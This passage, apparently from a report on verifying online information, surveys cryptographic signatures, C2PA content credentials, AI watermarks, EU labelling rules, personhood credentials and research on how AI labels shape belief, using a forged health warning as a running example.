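Signatures are only as secure as the mathematics behind them. Organisations are replacing some of the cryptography in use, and have done so more urgently since Anthropic and OpenAI announced new weaknesses in December 2026. If a signature method failed, forgers could sign new fakes with an agency's key. Nobody could tell the agency's old signatures from forgeries either, without a reliable record that they existed before the failure. An agency can avoid most of this by switching to a newer standard in time and signing its archive again.

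### Content credentials

A signature shows who vouched for a file, but not how the file was made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes a standard for recording a file's history. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's basic unit, the *manifest*, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI.

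The officer's camera would sign a record of the device and the time. Editing software would add an entry when staff trimmed the video or inserted subtitles, and the agency would sign the final version. A checking tool would then confirm that the signature is valid, that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, and that the file matches the hash in the manifest. Leica released the first consumer camera with this signing feature in October 2023. Google's Pixel 10 phone and some Nikon and Canon cameras now have it.

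According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a valid manifest cannot establish that the filmed scene is real or reveal events that nobody recorded. For example, a camera pointed at a screen playing a deepfake would correctly record when and where it filmed the screen.

The standard also has security problems. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that it fails to deliver even the two guarantees its designers claim, which are that checking tools can detect changes to the credentials and to most of the file. Adam Horshack used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's tool still showed the signature as valid. Another tool showed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. Golaszewski and colleagues also changed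 the location recorded in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool did not detect the change.

Genuine files can also fail the check. An image that Arizona's Secretary of State signed in a pilot project passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Expired certificates are one cause of such failures. Someone who saw a genuine health warning fail the check might reasonably conclude that it was fake.

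Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Media Integrity and Authentication*. They work at Microsoft, which co-founded the coalition. They examined 60 combinations of results from three checks: the manifest, an invisible watermark, and a database of *fingerprints*, which are hashes that stay similar when a file changes slightly. They found that 20 of these give high confidence that a file is exactly what the signer signed, assuming it was signed in a secure data centre. They accept that an ordinary offline camera cannot provide the same assurance.

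The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. A manifest is fairly good evidence when a careful institution signs the finished video on a secure server, but weaker when it depends on a device its owner can tamper with. Faults in the checking tools affect both cases. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism or legal evidence, and a health emergency seems to require at least as much reliability.

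### Watermarks and labels on AI output

AI companies can also mark what their systems generate. A watermark slightly alters the pixels, sound or wording in a pattern that software can detect but people cannot. Google's version is called SynthID. OpenAI adopted it in 2026, while Meta uses its own watermark, according to EBU Spotlight (2026).

In a simple text watermark, a secret rule marks half of all possible next words as "green", and the model slightly favours them. Ordinary text is about 50% green and watermarked text perhaps 60%. In a passage of 20 words, ordinary text would reach 60% by chance about one time in four, so this would be very weak evidence of a watermark. In a passage of 200 words, it would happen only about three times in 1,000.

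Short texts are also a problem for watermarking in practice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic will watermark text from future Claude models. The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice on marking AI content chose a threshold of 200 tokens because watermarking shorter texts would harm their quality. That is roughly 150 words, which is longer than many urgent warnings.

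A watermark is good evidence that AI helped to make something, but not that anyone meant to deceive. The health agency, for example, might have used AI to translate its warning. The absence of a watermark is much weaker evidence that AI wasn't used. EBU Spotlight found that SynthID's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. It also cites a Reuters analysis in which Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Each company's checker is also designed for its own content, and a forger can avoid them all by using a system that adds no watermark.

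The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the European Union's legal rules for marking AI output, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output so that machines can detect it. Those who use AI professionally must visibly or audibly label deepfakes by the time people first see or hear them. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters such as health, unless a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed it or an editor has taken responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

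The law's definition of a deepfake includes people who could plausibly exist, so it covers invented experts as well as impersonations. But the labelling duty does not apply to personal use, so someone who made a fake video of the medical officer as a prank and posted it online would not have to label it. A company that used the same video to sell a rival syrup would have to label it, but a company willing to do that might well ignore the rule.

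Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking their output. The European Commission says in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that more than 180 organisations have signed the voluntary code of practice. It is too early to judge how well the law works, but the first signs are mixed. When Indicator examined 13 AI providers in August, seven did not appear to offer a public detection tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised all the test images from the provider's own AI.

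Invisible marks also don't help people who cannot read them. Ball (2026) points out in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a provider can fully comply with the marking duty while a friend who receives the image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Most people depend on platforms to turn hidden marks into visible labels. In March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on platforms that had promised to add such labels. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

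Some of these failures happened because companies record the same information differently. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta's AI stored it in ordinary photo metadata, which LinkedIn did not read, while OpenAI and Google stored it in C2PA manifests, which Instagram did not seem to read. Pinterest read both formats but missed Google's more complex manifests. Such failures should become less common. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok has joined C2PA's steering committee. Young and colleagues describe a Californian law that will require large platforms to preserve and display these records from January 2027, as far as is technically feasible.

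### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose a credential that shows someone is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a tax office, first checks that an applicant is a person and has not already received a credential. The applicant stores the credential on a phone. When the person joins an online forum, the phone shows that it holds a valid credential by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The forum receives a pseudonym that works only there. If the same person tries to open a second account, the forum receives the same pseudonym and can refuse. Neither the issuer nor other sites can trace what the person does on the forum, even if they work together.

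These credentials would help most against one speaker posing as many. If a regulator accepted one comment per credential, a campaign submitting 20,000 comments would need the credentials of 20,000 people. The campaign could still pay people to lend theirs. And if five issuers each gave everyone a credential and the regulator accepted all five, one person could comment five times.

Credentials that prove a poster is human would help little if a father wanted to check that a video warning came from an agency. He would learn that a person had posted the video, but not that this person worked for the agency. A human forger would have a credential too, and anyone with a credential can post AI-generated text or video.

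Adler and colleagues assume that AI cannot pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography. The second assumption is less safe than it was when they wrote in August 2024, although the December 2026 statement said that the newer standards were unaffected.

One large system of this kind is World ID, from a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, which scans people's eyes with a device called the Orb. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) puts its users at about 17.9 million, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population. Zoom plans to use it to check participants in video calls. This might have helped in a case like the Arup fraud, but only if it had shown that the caller was the chief financial officer as well as human.

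### From the camera to a forwarded copy

The table shows the cough syrup warning's path to the father's phone, assuming the agency used C2PA equipment and added an invisible watermark to its genuine video.

| Step | What people can still check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The officer records the video | Device and time | Proof of who is speaking |
| Staff trim it and add subtitles | Original record and list of edits | The whole record, if their software does not support the standard |
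| The agency signs it and posts it on its website | Signature, edits and web address | Nothing that the agency recorded |
| The agency uploads it to a social media platform | Account name and badge, perhaps the watermark | Usually the manifest |
| A viewer records the screen and sends the copy to the cousin | Perhaps the watermark | Account name, badge and any manifest |
| The cousin forwards it to the father | Perhaps the watermark, if he has a tool that reads it | Any sign of the source except the cousin's word |

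Most of the proof in this chain disappears without anyone attacking it, because platforms compress videos and people copy them. By the last step, the father could not tell the genuine warning from a good imitation.

Young and colleagues suggest putting a reference number in the watermark, so that software could recover the original manifest from a database. However, the father's copy would no longer match the original hash, because the platform and the screen recording had changed the file. Young and colleagues would treat this result as low confidence and not show it to the public, since a forger could also have altered the content.

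But the father only needs to find the original. The officer could read out the agency's web address in the video, much as Hinton suggested a code that leads to a website with the same material. A forger can copy the address, but visitors will not find the forged warning there, so the address needs no protection as long as people recognise it. A forger could still read out a lookalike address, so it is safer to find the agency through a search or a doctor. Finding a matching warning is also stronger evidence than finding none, because the agency may not have posted it yet.

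Premise 6 is therefore too strong for warnings from established institutions. A father willing to spend a few minutes can find out whether the agency issued the warning, without the newer technology. The premise may still hold for people who never check, and it is unclear how many people would check.

A successful check confirms only who issued the warning. The signature would still be valid if the agency's laboratory had made a mistake or a minister had pressed the agency to exaggerate.

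### How labels change what people believe

In an experiment with a representative sample of British adults, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people considered a text less accurate when it had an AI label. Labels seem to have a weaker effect on behaviour. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites experiments in which labels that only disclosed AI use had little effect on whether people intended to engage with misleading posts.

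Labels can also affect items that don't have them. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and half of each group had AI-generated images. Some participants saw no labels, some saw labels on all the AI-generated images, and others saw a mixture of correct and incorrect labels.

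The labels helped slightly with the posts that lawmakers worry about most, false claims with AI-generated images. People recognised these claims as false 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people in the groups with labels also believed fewer true claims illustrated with AI-generated images and more false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Their overall ability to tell true claims from false fell slightly, from a d′ of 0.47 to 0.41, a drop that was only just statistically significant. People seem to have treated the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, although it only described how the image was made.

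Psychologists had found a similar pattern with fact-checks, known as the *implied truth effect*. Warnings on some false stories make people more willing to believe stories without warnings, because they assume those stories have passed a check. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy.

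Trusting unlabelled items somewhat more is sometimes reasonable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips are fake, and nobody labels a genuine clip or signs a fake one. The table shows the probability that a clip with neither a label nor a signature is fake.

| Marks in use | Clips without a mark | Share of those that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10% |
| Labels on 14% of fakes (Instagram's rate) | 986 | 9% |
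| Labels on 67% of fakes (LinkedIn's and Pinterest's rate) | 933 | 4% |
| Signatures on 5% of genuine clips | 955 | 10% |
| Signatures on 90% of genuine clips | 190 | 53% |

At Instagram's rate, a missing label should reassure people very little. Even LinkedIn's rate makes labels look more reliable than they would be against deliberate fakes, because Indicator used well-known tools whose marks the platforms had promised to read, and a deceiver would try to avoid those marks.

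The last row shows the opposite problem, doubt about genuine clips without a signature. Young and colleagues expect that people may become more sceptical of content without provenance information as they get used to seeing that information. If nearly all genuine clips had signatures, this scepticism would be justified on average but mistaken for the 90 genuine clips without one. Signatures are still rare on what people watch, so a missing one is almost no reason for doubt.

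A label can also discredit a genuine warning directly. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to an authentic image, such as erasing a small mark. The tool accurately records that AI altered the image, and a platform that shows only a general AI label then makes the image look synthetic. The syrup's manufacturer could do this to the agency's photographs and point to the label as evidence that they are fake. Showing viewers the original and the edited area would largely prevent this.

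It is less clear how often people notice these marks. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants in the labelled groups about the labels beforehand, but people using a real feed may not be told. These experiments also tested labels on AI content, so they provide little evidence about whether people would look for a signature on a genuine warning.

### People who cannot easily prove who they are

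An employee at the syrup factory might have known about the solvent before the agency did, and provenance records could expose that person. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary maker films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to give the footage to reporters anonymously. She was asked for her name and email address when she installed her editing software, which supports C2PA, so the footage might reveal who she is. Removing the provenance record would protect her but leave the footage without proof of its origin.

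A personhood credential would show that the factory employee was human, but not that the employee had seen the solvent. A similar credential could prove employment without revealing the employee's name, but the factory would have to issue it. The employee's best option may be to show the evidence to a regulator or journalist, who can then publish it under their own name. The public would have to trust the regulator or journalist, as it has to trust the organisers of an open letter to check its anonymous signers.

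Experts without an institution have nobody to confirm that a key is theirs. They can still sign with the same key for years, which shows that their warnings all came from one source and lets readers judge their record, even if they use a pseudonym. This does not help someone whose first public statement is the warning.

People in poor countries are less likely to own a recent phone or camera that signs what it records. Young and colleagues mention people who film human rights abuses without access to provenance tools, and Adler and colleagues list equal access among the main risks of personhood credentials. Fortune (2026) suggests that opting out of such checks could eventually be difficult in parts of the digital economy.

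If signatures became normal in rich countries, audiences there might start to doubt an unsigned video from a rural clinic reporting a new outbreak. A national health ministry or a regional health body could call the clinic, confirm the report and sign the video on its behalf. That would take staff time and a working phone line, but the clinic would not need a new camera.
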